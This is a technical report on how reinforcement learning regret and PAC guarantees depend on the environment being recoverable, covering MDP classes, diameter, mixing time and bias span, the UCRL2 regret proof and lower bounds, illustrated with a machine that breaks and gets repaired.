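# Recoverability assumptions behind reinforcement learning regret bounds

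## Regret, PAC guarantees and a machine that can break

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour in response. Theorists have proved many guarantees for such agents, the best known being regret bounds. A regret bound is an upper limit on how much less reward an agent earns while learning than it would have earned had it known the best behaviour from the start. Each guarantee holds only for a certain class of environments. What must be true of an environment for learning by trial and error to come with a guarantee?

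Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or tacitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why theorists make this assumption. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which.

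The agent earns a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Consider two such worlds, identical except that the actions have swapped roles. The agent has seen nothing when it makes its first choice, so it picks the first action with the same probability q in both worlds. It lands in Hell with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more. In that world the agent expects to lose at least half of the available reward, however long it runs and whatever it learns afterwards.

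### The model and the yardstick

The usual formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the standard learning problem, the agent knows which states and actions exist and must learn the rewards and probabilities by acting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

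A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the current state ("in state 3, turn left"), while a general policy may use the whole history. A learning algorithm is a general policy, since its action in a given state depends on past observations.

To compare policies over an unlimited future one needs a single number, and the usual choice is the gain, the long-run average reward per step:

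g(s) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × the expected reward over T steps from state s.

*Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes the gain as the reward per step of a system in its steady state. For a factory that follows one schedule indefinitely, the gain is the daily output after the start-up period. A million steps of zero reward at the beginning do not change it.

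The optimal gain, g*, is the highest gain that any policy achieves. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) restates the textbook result that in a finite MDP, a single stationary, deterministic policy achieves g* from every state. An optimal policy can therefore be written as a list with one action per state, even when it is hard to find. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that g* is constant in a communicating MDP, where some policy leads from any state to any other, but may vary from state to state in a multichain one. Most regret theory, including *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), is limited to MDPs where g* is constant.

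With g* in hand, the definition of regret is short. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, take T steps at the optimal gain and subtract what the learner collected:

Regret(T) = T·g* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Regret is the reward a learner loses by not knowing the environment in advance. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the loss per step goes to zero. Sublinear regret matters because, as Bartlett and Tewari (2009) explain in *REGAL*, it means the learner's expected average reward converges to the optimal value, which nobody could have computed without knowing the MDP.

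Suppose regret is 100√T. After a million steps the learner has lost 100,000 units of reward, or 0.1 per step; after a hundred million it has lost a million, or 0.01 per step. The average loss keeps falling even while the total rises. Linear regret, say 0.1·T, means that the learner is as far from the best policy at the end as it was at the start.

Regret is a stricter measure than it may seem, because Jaksch and colleagues compare the learner's rewards with those the optimal policy would earn on its own trajectory, not on the learner's. If the learner breaks something in the first hour, the benchmark still includes the rewards available when that thing works. A regret bound must also hold for every MDP in a class, so the learner cannot specialise in those where mistakes can be undone. Together, these requirements mean that the guarantee fails if even one environment in the class allows a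 permanent mistake that the learner cannot recognise in advance.

### PAC bounds

The other common guarantee is PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". A PAC bound limits, with high probability, either the number of samples an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy or the number of times it acts noticeably worse than one.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines the PAC guarantee precisely for episodic tasks, in which the agent starts afresh every H steps. The definition uses a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. (Papers usually write ε for the tolerance, but this report uses ε for a repair probability.) It counts the episodes in which the expected return of the agent's policy falls more than η short of the best possible. The algorithm is PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that count stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the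 number of actions, H, 1/η and log(1/δ).

Regret is the sum of an algorithm's shortfalls across episodes, while a PAC bound limits the number of episodes in which the shortfall exceeds a tolerance η. Neither guarantee automatically implies the other. A regret bound does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. Dann and colleagues point out that in choosing drug treatments, this could mean counting severe complications and mild side effects in the same sum. A PAC algorithm may fall short by η/2 in every episode forever, and many do because they stop learning once they find a policy within the tolerance.

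A PAC bound converts into a regret bound, though a weak one. If the learner makes at most about 1/η² large mistakes and loses at most η in every other episode, its total loss over T episodes is at most of order 1/η² + η·T. The best choice of η is about T^(−1/3), which makes both terms about T^(2/3). That is sublinear, but much worse than the √T that good regret algorithms achieve. Dann and colleagues address this with a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes at every tolerance simultaneously and yields both PAC and regret guarantees.

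They also prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret for all T and a finite PAC bound at a small enough tolerance, even across very simple problems with two actions. Suppose an algorithm stops testing the action that looks worse after finitely many tries. In a problem where that action is actually better, the algorithm has some probability of being misled, and it then loses a fixed amount on every later step. An algorithm with sublinear regret must therefore return infinitely often to actions that look worse. If all damage is recoverable, these retests are harmless and can become rare enough to add little regret. If each retest carried a small fixed chance of permanent damage, that damage would be certain to occur eventually.

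### Why bandits need no recovery assumption

The two-action problems in that proof are bandits, named after the slot machine. In each round, the learner chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the learner. Every arm is available in every round, whatever the learner did before. A bandit can be treated as an MDP with a single state.

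The expected regret is therefore a simple sum over arms. Each arm contributes the gap between the best arm's average reward and its own, times its expected number of pulls. If the best arm's average reward is 0.9 and another's is 0.5, then 200 pulls of the worse arm add 80 to the expected regret. That amount is the same whether the pulls come at the beginning or are spread over a year, and whichever other arms the learner pulls in between. Each pull gives the learner information, adds at most a known amount to the expected regret, and leaves its later options unchanged.

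In an MDP, an action yields a reward and also moves the agent to another state, which changes which choices remain and what they are worth. The loss from trying an action therefore includes all the reward the agent forgoes until it gets back to a state as good as the one it left. Jaksch and colleagues note that a learner that explores a suboptimal action may end up in a "bad part" of the MDP and may need up to D steps to reach a good part again. Here D is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. They conclude that a finite diameter seems necessary for interesting regret bounds.

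Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, sort the field along the same line. In the standard model of online learning, to which bandits are close kin, actions have no permanent effect on the environment. Online reinforcement learning does allow lasting effects, but its theorems typically assume either that no effect is irreversible or that someone resets the agent at the start of each episode. The definition of PAC for episodic tasks contains such a reset. In the medical reading each episode is a new patient, and a disastrous treatment of one does nothing to the starting condition of the next. (It does plenty to the first patient, of course, but the bound records that as one bad episode.)

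### The repair example

In a simple example, a machine is either working (W) or broken (B). In W, the agent has two actions. "Careful" gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the machine in W. "Fast" gives a reward of 1, but with probability p it also moves the machine to B. In B, every action gives a reward of 0, and the machine returns to W with probability ε at each step.

The gain of always choosing careful is 0.5. For the gain of always choosing fast, follow the machine through one full cycle, from a repair to the next repair. It works for 1/p steps on average before it breaks, and each of those steps pays 1. It then stays broken for 1/ε steps on average and earns nothing. The gain is the reward per cycle divided by the length of the cycle:

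g(fast) = (1/p) / (1/p + 1/ε) = ε/(p + ε).

The steady state gives the same answer. Let w be the long-run share of time in W. Breakages and repairs must balance, so w·p = (1 − w)·ε, which gives w = ε/(p + ε). The fast policy earns 1 in that share of steps.

Fast beats careful when ε/(p + ε) > 1/2, which simplifies to ε > p, so the fast setting is better exactly when the machine is quicker to mend than to break. Mixing the two settings does not help. If the agent chooses fast a fraction q of the time in W, the gain is ε(1 + q)/(2(ε + q·p)), which rises with q when ε > p and falls with q when ε < p, so the best q is always 0 or 1.

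With the breakage probability held at p = 0.01, the figures are these:

| Repair probability ε | Average repair time | Gain of fast | Gain of careful | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.909 | 0.5 | fast |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | a tie |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.091 | 0.5 | careful |

Machines like this are common in the theory. Bartlett and Tewari use one in a lower-bound argument. At each step, the agent leaves the rewarding state with probability δ and returns from the unrewarding one with probability α. The gain is α/(α + δ), which is the same formula with different letters.

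Now suppose the agent knows neither p nor ε. It can learn about p by running the machine fast and counting the steps until something breaks. Until then, it receives a reward of 1 per step, twice what it would get by running the machine carefully. But this teaches it nothing about ε. Observations of a working machine carry no information about how long a repair takes, so the agent can learn about ε only by breaking the machine and waiting.

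Each step in B earns 0.5 less than careful operation, so an average repair loses 0.5/ε units of reward, which is 5 when ε = 0.1 and 500 when ε = 0.001. Before the breakage, fast earns an extra 0.5 per step, which adds up to 50 on average. Over a full cycle, an agent that chooses fast therefore ends up, on average, 45 units ahead of careful operation when ε = 0.1 and 450 behind when ε = 0.001.

An agent can't avoid this problem by always playing careful. That policy does perfectly well if ε = 0.001, but if ε = 0.1 it forgoes 0.409 in reward per step, or about 409,000 over a million steps, so its regret is linear. A guarantee that covers both cases therefore requires the agent to try fast and risk being in the case where that is a mistake. Over a long run, the resulting loss is small. Ten full cycles with ε = 0.001 lose about 4,500 in reward, or 0.0045 per step over a million steps, and ten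 observed repairs are easily enough to distinguish an average repair time of 1,000 steps from one of 10.

The agent cannot learn how long repairs tend to take until the machine has broken. If ε = 0.1, the chance of fifty steps without a repair is about half a percent, so seeing such a run makes that value very unlikely. By then the agent is already in B, where no action shortens the wait. If ε is 0.001, there is a 37 percent chance that the machine is still down after a thousand steps.

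*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives a similar example, in which the learner knows the form of the MDP but not the value of one transition probability, also written ε. The optimal gain is 1 for every positive ε and 1/2 when ε is zero, and the two cases call for different actions. In the repair machine the best action changes at ε = p instead, but the learner's difficulty is similar because ε determines both which policy is optimal and how much reward the learner loses while estimating ε. Without a positive lower bound on ε, the agent cannot bound the reward it will lose in its first breakage.

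## Ergodic, communicating and weakly communicating worlds

Papers on regret usually assume that the environment belongs to a class of MDPs defined by which states an agent can reach from which others. They rarely state a lower bound on a repair probability.

The definitions all start from a stationary policy. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) sort the states of such a chain into two kinds. A state is recurrent if an agent that leaves it returns with probability 1, and transient if the agent visits it only finitely often. Recurrent states form recurrent classes, in which every state can be reached from every other and which the agent cannot leave. A finite chain has at least one such class,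 and the agent eventually enters one and stays there. The policy's long-run average reward therefore depends only on what happens inside its recurrent classes and on which of them the agent enters.

### Every policy, or some policy

In an ergodic MDP, every policy produces a single recurrent class that contains all the states, so the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. For example, a taxi driver who must accept every fare is in an ergodic world if passengers travel between all the city's districts. If she may refuse fares at the airport, the world is no longer ergodic, because she can wait there forever and never return to the suburbs. Ergodicity therefore excludes any world in which the agent can permanently avoid a state, including a dangerous one.

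In a unichain MDP, every policy still produces a single recurrent class, but there may also be transient states. The city with the airport exception is unichain. Passengers elsewhere eventually take the driver to the airport, so she ends up either circulating through the whole city or parked at the airport. If she can also refuse fares at the railway station, the MDP is no longer unichain. The policy of staying at whichever of the two she reaches first has two recurrent classes, and where she ends up depends on where she started.

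Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, call the unichain condition too stringent because two places where the agent can stay put are enough to violate it. When transitions are deterministic, the condition holds only if any two cycles share a state. Joining two unichain worlds by a path in each direction usually gives a world that is not unichain. The condition can also fail in real maintenance models. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025), which concerns the upkeep of a system with spare components, gives a repair policy with two recurrent classes. In one of them, the policy repairs only components of the first type.

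An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The policy may differ from pair to pair. The taxi driver's MDP with two waiting places is communicating, since she can always start accepting fares again. The class excludes any MDP with a step that no later actions can reverse. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, mention skiers who avoid going down into a valley with no lift, and a robot helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash. A finite MDP is communicating if and only if its diameter is finite, as Wang, Wang and Yang (2022) recall in *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP*.

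A weakly communicating world has a single closed set of states that communicate, and it may also have states that every policy leaves for good on the way to that set. The first day in a new job is such a state, because nobody can remain in it or return to it. The class excludes irreversible steps that the agent could have avoided. The valley without a lift therefore still fails, because the skier could have stayed at the top for as long as she liked. The class also excludes forks with more than one permanent destination, such as Heaven or Hell.

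This report calls every remaining MDP multichain, but other authors use the word differently. Dewanto and Gallagher give a strict sense, in which an MDP is multichain if at least one policy has two or more recurrent classes, and a loose sense, which covers every MDP. The taxi city with two waiting places is multichain in the strict sense even though it is communicating. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) follows the loose usage, so it places the weakly communicating class inside the multichain one. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls an MDP "noncommunicating" if it is not weakly communicating.

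Arora and colleagues give two chains of inclusions from ergodic to weakly communicating MDPs, one through unichain MDPs and the other through communicating MDPs. The unichain and communicating classes overlap, but neither contains the other. For example, the city with two waiting places is communicating but not unichain, while the city with one waiting place, preceded by a compulsory training day, is unichain but not communicating.

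Every unichain MDP is weakly communicating. If the agent picks all its actions at random, it ends up in a single recurrent class, and no action leads out of that class because random play tries every action there. If another policy could keep the agent outside the class forever, that policy would have one recurrent class outside and another inside, which the unichain condition forbids. Therefore, under every policy, the agent eventually leaves the outside states for good.

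### What authors mean by "ergodic"

Authors use "ergodic" both for conditions that must hold under every policy and for conditions that need to hold only under some policy, so the difference is easy to overlook. Bartlett and Tewari use it in the strict sense above, as does *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which treats "recurrent" and "ergodic" as synonyms. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other with probability 1 under a suitable policy, which is the condition for a communicating MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel use the word the same way, and explain informally that in an ergodic environment any mistake can be forgiven eventually.

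In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter requires at least one policy to visit every state infinitely often, and remarks that others often require this of every policy. In a finite MDP, his condition is again equivalent to the MDP being communicating, since an agent that acts at random in a communicating MDP keeps visiting every state.

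The word also applies to things other than MDPs. Dewanto and Gallagher call a class of states ergodic if it is recurrent and aperiodic, meaning that the agent's returns to a state follow no fixed rhythm. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) speaks of ergodic policies, which let the agent recover from any state it has visited. (Economists have yet another sense, to do with whether averages over time match averages over many people.)

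So when a theorem assumes ergodicity, it matters which definition it uses. Under the strict definition, the agent eventually reaches the good states whatever policy it follows, whereas the loose one guarantees only that some policy leads back to them, and the agent has to find and follow it.

Either way, the assumption rules out permanent damage. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors present it as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They point out that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored to any reasonable extent. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption with that of Gaussian noise. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a real one because its designers assumed that catastrophic failure was impossible.

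### The repair machine in each class

The repair machine moves between these classes as its two probabilities change.

Suppose p and ε are both positive. Running the machine fast eventually leads from W to B, and a repair leads back, so the MDP is communicating. It is also unichain, because "always fast" has the single recurrent class {W, B} and "always careful" has the single recurrent class {W}. It is not ergodic, because an agent that is always careful never reaches B once the machine is working. The machine would be ergodic only if it also broke occasionally on the careful setting. A theorem for strictly ergodic MDPs therefore does not cover a machine that the agent can run safely.

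If p = 0 and ε is positive, a working machine never breaks. B is still a state of the MDP, and a machine that starts there gets repaired, but no action leads from W to B. The MDP is therefore weakly communicating but not communicating. Its diameter is infinite because the expected time to get from W to B is infinite, yet the agent cannot make a permanent mistake. An infinite diameter alone is therefore not enough to determine whether mistakes are permanent.

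When p is positive and ε = 0, a breakage is permanent. "Always careful" now has two recurrent classes, {W} and {B}, so the MDP is multichain. Which class applies depends on the machine's starting state. The MDP is not weakly communicating, because the agent can stay in W forever but can't return to it from B, which is a trap.

In the fourth combination, both probabilities are zero. This MDP is also multichain, but an agent that starts in W can never leave it. An MDP can therefore be multichain without exposing a particular agent to a trap.

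### One optimal gain or several

In a communicating MDP the optimal gain g* is the same from every state. For any two states x and y, an agent in y can travel to x in at most D steps on average and then follow the best policy from x. The expected reward lost on the way is finite, so it does not affect the average reward per step over an infinite horizon. The optimal gain from y is therefore at least as high as that from x, and the same argument with x and y swapped shows that the two are equal.

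The same reasoning covers weakly communicating MDPs. Whatever the agent does, it leaves the transient states after a finite number of steps on average and enters the communicating set. Arora and colleagues note that if the transitions are deterministic, this takes no more steps than there are states.

For the repair machine with both probabilities positive, g* is the larger of 0.5 and ε/(p + ε) from both W and B. If p = 0 and ε is positive, it is 1 from both. If p is positive and ε = 0, the argument fails because the agent cannot get from B to W. The optimal gain is then 0.5 from W, where the agent should be careful, and 0 from B.

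In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every starting state, but the gain of other policies can depend on where they start. For example, a taxi driver who always stays where she is may earn more at the airport than at the station, even though her city is communicating. Wang and colleagues state in passing that every policy has a constant gain in a weakly communicating MDP, which this example refutes. The lemma they derive from this claim still holds, because its proof requires only that a policy's gain is a weighted average of suitably scaled discounted values.

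When g* varies from state to state, regret no longer has a single benchmark. Bartlett and Tewari give a related reason for restricting themselves to weakly communicating MDPs, the most general of the four classes they list. In a general MDP, the agent might start in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards, so no regret guarantee is possible unless the criterion changes.

A regret measure can easily account for a bad starting state by comparing the agent with the best policy from that state. Traps that the agent enters during learning are harder to deal with. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, cite Bartlett and Tewari for the argument that low regret is unattainable in general MDPs because the agent may become trapped among low-reward states.

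In the repair example with p = 0.01, an agent that must do well if ε = 0.1 has to risk a breakage. If ε is zero, then after a breakage the agent gets 0.5 less reward per step, forever, than a careful agent that also started in W, so changing the benchmark to the best policy from W does not help.

### Mixing time, diameter and span

Class membership is yes-or-no, so a machine can be communicating whether its repairs take ten steps on average or a billion. A useful bound needs a number that distinguishes these cases, and *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) lists three standard ones: the diameter, the span of the optimal bias and the uniform mixing time.

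The mixing time of a policy measures how quickly the agent's starting point ceases to matter. Under a policy that mixes, the probabilities of finding the agent in each state settle down to a fixed long-run distribution ν. Zurek and Chen define the mixing time τ as the smallest t ≥ 1 for which

(sum over states s′ of |P(agent in s′ after t steps) − ν(s′)|) ≤ 1/2,

whichever state the agent started from. The uniform mixing time is the largest τ among all stationary deterministic policies.

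Under "always careful" with ε = 0.1, the long-run distribution puts all its weight on W. A machine that starts in B is still there after t steps with probability 0.9^t, so the sum is 2 × 0.9^t, which first drops below 1/2 at t = 14. "Always fast" with p = 0.01 mixes after 12 steps, so the uniform mixing time is 14.

Because the uniform mixing time is a maximum over policies, a single policy that does not mix makes it infinite. A policy can fail to mix because it has two recurrent classes, as with the taxi driver who stays put, or because it is periodic. A worker who alternates strictly between day and night shifts works each shift half the time in the long run, but her shift on any given date is certain, so the probabilities never approach one half. Zurek and Chen point out that every upper bound stated in terms of the uniform mixing time therefore depends on the strong assumption that all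 stationary deterministic policies mix.

Wang and colleagues argue that the worst policy need not affect how hard it is to learn the best one. Earlier proofs had to control all policies at once because they treated the algorithm's output policy as arbitrary.

Neither the mixing time nor the diameter bounds the other. If the repair machine breaks with probability one in a million and ε = 0.1, the diameter is a million steps because the trip from W to B takes that long on average, but the uniform mixing time is still 14. If the shift worker instead repeats a shift with probability 0.001 and otherwise alternates, she reaches the other shift in 1.001 steps on average, but the mixing time is 347. That mixing time grows without limit as the probability of a repeat shrinks to zero. Wang and colleagues use examples of the same form to show that either quantity can be arbitrarily larger than the other.

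The span of the optimal bias is at most the diameter D and, as Wang and colleagues prove, at most 8τ, where τ is the uniform mixing time. Their proof compares the rewards the agent collects from two different starting states. The effect of the starting state at least halves every τ steps, so the differences add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … and total less than 4τ within a recurrent class. A last step doubles this to 8τ. According to *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024), the diameter bound motivated work that replaces D with the span in existing regret bounds.

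For the repair machine all three numbers are easy to calculate:

| p | ε | Class | Diameter | Uniform mixing time | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | communicating | 100 | 14 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | communicating | 1,000 | 1,386 | 500 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | communicating | 1,000,000 | 14 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.1 | weakly communicating | infinite | 14 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | multichain | infinite | infinite | 0 |

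The diameter is the larger of 1/p, the expected time until the machine breaks, and 1/ε, the expected time to repair it. When ε is positive, the span is g*/ε, the reward an optimal agent misses while waiting for one repair.

The zero in the last row follows from the definition of bias, which counts rewards from a state relative to the gain from that same state. In W a careful agent earns 0.5 per step and the gain is 0.5, while in B it earns nothing and the gain is 0, so both biases are zero. The permanent loss of 0.5 per step appears only in the gain.

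## How a finite diameter yields a regret bound

The best-known regret bound for a single, uninterrupted run depends on the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues define it as

For each ordered pair of distinct states s and s′, some stationary policy minimizes the expected number of steps an agent starting in s takes to first reach s′. The diameter D is the largest of these minimum expected times over all such pairs.

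The definition of D takes the minimum over policies inside the maximum over pairs of states, so each pair may have its own fastest policy. For the repair machine, D is max(1/p, 1/ε), which is 100 when p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

That 100 is the average time it takes to break the machine. The definition ignores rewards, so D includes the time needed to reach bad states as well as the time needed to leave them. D also grows with the number of states, however well connected they are. Jaksch and colleagues show that with S states and A actions per state, D is at least log S/log A − 3.

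### The UCRL2 algorithm

Jaksch and colleagues prove their bound for an algorithm called UCRL2, short for "upper confidence reinforcement learning". Its inputs are the lists of states and actions and a failure probability δ. It follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means that the agent acts as if it were in the best world that its data still allow.

For each state and action, the algorithm records the number of tries N, the average reward, and the share of tries that led to each next state. It then builds confidence regions around these estimates. At step t, a mean reward is plausible if it lies within √(3.5·log(2SAt/δ)/N) of the observed average. A set of transition probabilities is plausible if its absolute differences from the observed shares add up to at most √(14·S·log(2At/δ)/N). Both widths shrink like 1/√N. Jaksch and colleagues choose the constants so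 that the true MDP falls outside these regions at step t with probability at most δ/(15t⁶), and these probabilities have a finite sum even over an unlimited run.

UCRL2 then searches the plausible set for the MDP with the highest optimal gain. The search, called extended value iteration, works like ordinary planning except that the agent also chooses the transition probabilities from within the confidence regions. For each state and action, it shifts as much probability as the region permits from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. For a repair machine that gives more reward when it works, it chooses the lowest plausible p and the highest plausible ε.

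The agent follows the resulting policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, and then it computes a new policy from all the data so far. The stretches between computations are called episodes, and each starts in the state where the last one ended, without a reset. There are at most S·A·log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes in T steps. For the repair machine, which has two states and two actions, this means at most 83 policies in a million steps.

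The doubling rule also makes the agent abandon plans that never reach the goal. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) studies tasks in which an agent must reach a goal state at the lowest cost and some policies never get there. When every step costs the same, UCRL2 still has a regret guarantee, because an agent that keeps missing the goal eventually doubles a count and replans. Replanning helps only if the goal is still reachable, so the paper's main results assume that from every state some policy reaches the goal in a finite expected time. The paper calls the longest of these times the SSP-diameter, after "stochastic shortest path".

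### Where the proof needs a way back

The theorem for UCRL2 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any starting state and any T > 1,

Regret(T) ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

The proof starts from optimism. If the plausible set contains the true MDP, then the gain g̃ of the most favourable plausible MDP is at least g*, apart from a small computing error. Regret is therefore at most the total amount by which g̃ exceeds the rewards the agent actually receives. (The episodes in which the plausible set misses the true MDP add at most √T, with high probability.)

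To find that excess, let h̃ be the bias in the optimistic MDP, r̃ its rewards and p̃ its transition probabilities. The letters without a tilde stand for the true values. Under the optimistic policy, g̃ − r̃(s) equals the expected change in h̃ over one step from s, when the step follows p̃. Adding and subtracting the true quantities gives, for each step,

g̃ − r = (r̃ − r) + Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′))·h̃(s′) + (Σ p(s′)·h̃(s′) − h̃(s)),

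where the sums run over next states s′.

The reward error, r̃ − r, is at most of order 1/√N. The last bracket is the expected change in h̃ over a real step. Summed over an episode, these changes reduce to the difference between the final and initial values of h̃, plus random noise. The middle sum, the transition error weighted by h̃, dominates.

Suppose the agent's optimistic model puts the probability that the fast setting breaks the machine at 0.005, when it is actually 0.01. If a breakage loses the agent 10 units of reward, the model overestimates the value of each fast step by 0.005 × 10 = 0.05. If a breakage loses 500 units, the same error in probability produces an overestimate of 2.5. The proof therefore needs a bound on the range of h̃, the difference between its highest and lowest values, which confidence regions alone don't provide.

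Let u(s) be the highest expected reward that an agent could collect in i steps from state s in the optimistic calculation. Recoverability limits the range of u by the same reasoning that makes g* the same from every state. An agent in s′ could reach s″ in at most D steps on average and then act as if it had started there. It would miss at most D of the i rewards on average, each worth at most 1, so u(s′) is at least u(s″) − D. This route is available in the optimistic calculation because the true transition probabilities are among the plausible ones. The range of u is therefore at most D for every i, and so is the range of h̃.

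If ε = 0, there is no walk from B to W, and in the true machine the difference in value between the two states grows without limit as i increases. (The communicating assumption has a smaller job as well: it guarantees that extended value iteration converges.)

Everything after this inequality is addition. Both p̃ and p lie within the confidence width of the observed shares, so their absolute differences add up to at most twice that width. Shifting h̃ by a constant changes nothing in the middle sum, since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so one can centre h̃ to lie between −D/2 and D/2. The weighted transition error on one step is then at most

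D·√(14·S·log(2AT/δ)/N).

For one action in one state, 1/√N summed over n visits is at most about 2√n. The agent updates its estimates only between episodes, which raises the factor from 2 to 1 + √2. The sum of √n over all S·A state-action pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly among them, which gives S·A·√(T/(SA)) = √(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives D·√S·√(SAT) = D·S·√(AT), up to constants and logarithms. The noise and the end-of-episode differences from the last bracket add only about D√T and D·S·A·log T, respectively.

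D appears only in the analysis of UCRL2, so the agent can run the algorithm without knowing D, but then it can't tell how good its guarantee is. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2013) point out that the range of the optimistic values never exceeds D and so gives a natural lower estimate, but that a tight upper estimate seems hard to get from data. Their method has to use a guess for D that grows with time. When the guess grows like log T, their regret bound includes an additive constant that may be as large as 2^D.

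The argument also works if the rewards and transition probabilities change a limited number of times. For ℓ − 1 changes, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 on a fixed schedule and obtain regret of order ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√A, provided the diameter never exceeds D. A change that left the agent unable to reach some states would violate that condition.

### No algorithm can avoid the diameter

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound, because the factor of D in the upper bound could simply come from a loose proof. For any algorithm, any S and A of at least 10, any D ≥ 20·log S/log A and any T ≥ DSA, there is an MDP with diameter D in which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT).

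The construction uses about S/2 machines much like the one in the repair example. Each gives a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is broken, and it breaks with probability c = 4/D whatever the agent does. When a machine is broken, the agent can choose among about A/2 repair methods, each of which succeeds with probability c per step, except that one method in one machine succeeds with the slightly higher probability c + x. The machines are joined through their broken states in a tree so that the agent can travel between them.

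An agent that knows the better method earns about x/(4c) more reward per step than one that doesn't. Distinguishing a success probability of c from one of c + x takes roughly c/x² tries, and there are about SA/4 candidate methods to test. If x is about √(SA·c/T), testing them all would take up the whole run. The agent then loses about T·x/(4c), which is of order √(SAT/c), or √(DSAT) since D is of order 1/c.

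The diameter affects regret even when recovery is certain, as it is for every machine in this family. When repairs take longer, the agent completes fewer of them in T steps and has less evidence about which repair method is best. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a similar bound and warn that a published counterpart for the bias span has no rigorous proof.

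### From D to √D

The upper bound of Jaksch and colleagues exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √(DS), ignoring logarithms, and they conjectured that the lower bound has the right powers of D and S. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2019) removes much of the gap with a variant called UCRL2B. Its regret is of order √(D·Γ·S·A·T), plus a term of order D²S²A that grows only logarithmically with T. Here Γ is the largest number of states to which a single action can lead.

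The original proof assumes that the bias can vary by as much as D at every step. For each state the agent visits, Fruit and colleagues measure the bias relative to its average over the next states, and they use inequalities that depend on the variance of this difference. They also add up the error state by state, whereas the original proof multiplied the total error by the largest value of the bias.

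This saves a factor of √D because a setback that takes many steps to undo cannot happen on every step. In the repair machine, let p = ε = 0.01, so that D = 100 and the two states differ in bias by D/2 = 50. The machine changes state on only one step in a hundred, so the standard deviation of the next state's bias is about √D/2 = 5.

In *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) replace part of the dependence on D with a local diameter, the longest expected travel time between any two states that can directly follow a given state. In a corridor of a hundred rooms where the agent always moves one room left or right, the diameter is at least 99, but the local diameter is 2 in every interior room, so that part of the bound depends on how long it takes to undo a single step. The local and global diameters coincide in the lower-bound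 construction, so the improvement doesn't contradict the lower bound. Bourel and colleagues also report that the EBF algorithm has a bound without the extra factor of √Γ if the learner knows an upper limit on the bias span, but that it has no efficient implementation.

### Logarithmic regret

The √T bounds hold for all communicating MDPs with a given D, S and A at once. In any one of them, regret eventually grows much more slowly. Jaksch and colleagues show that UCRL2 spends at most 34²·D²S²A·log(T/δ)/η² steps in episodes whose average regret is above η. Take η to be half the difference between the best gain and the second-best gain of any policy. Then an episode that is long enough and stays below η must be following an optimal policy. The expected regret is therefore of order

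D²·S²·A·log T / (best gain − second-best gain),

plus a constant that depends on how quickly each policy's average reward settles.

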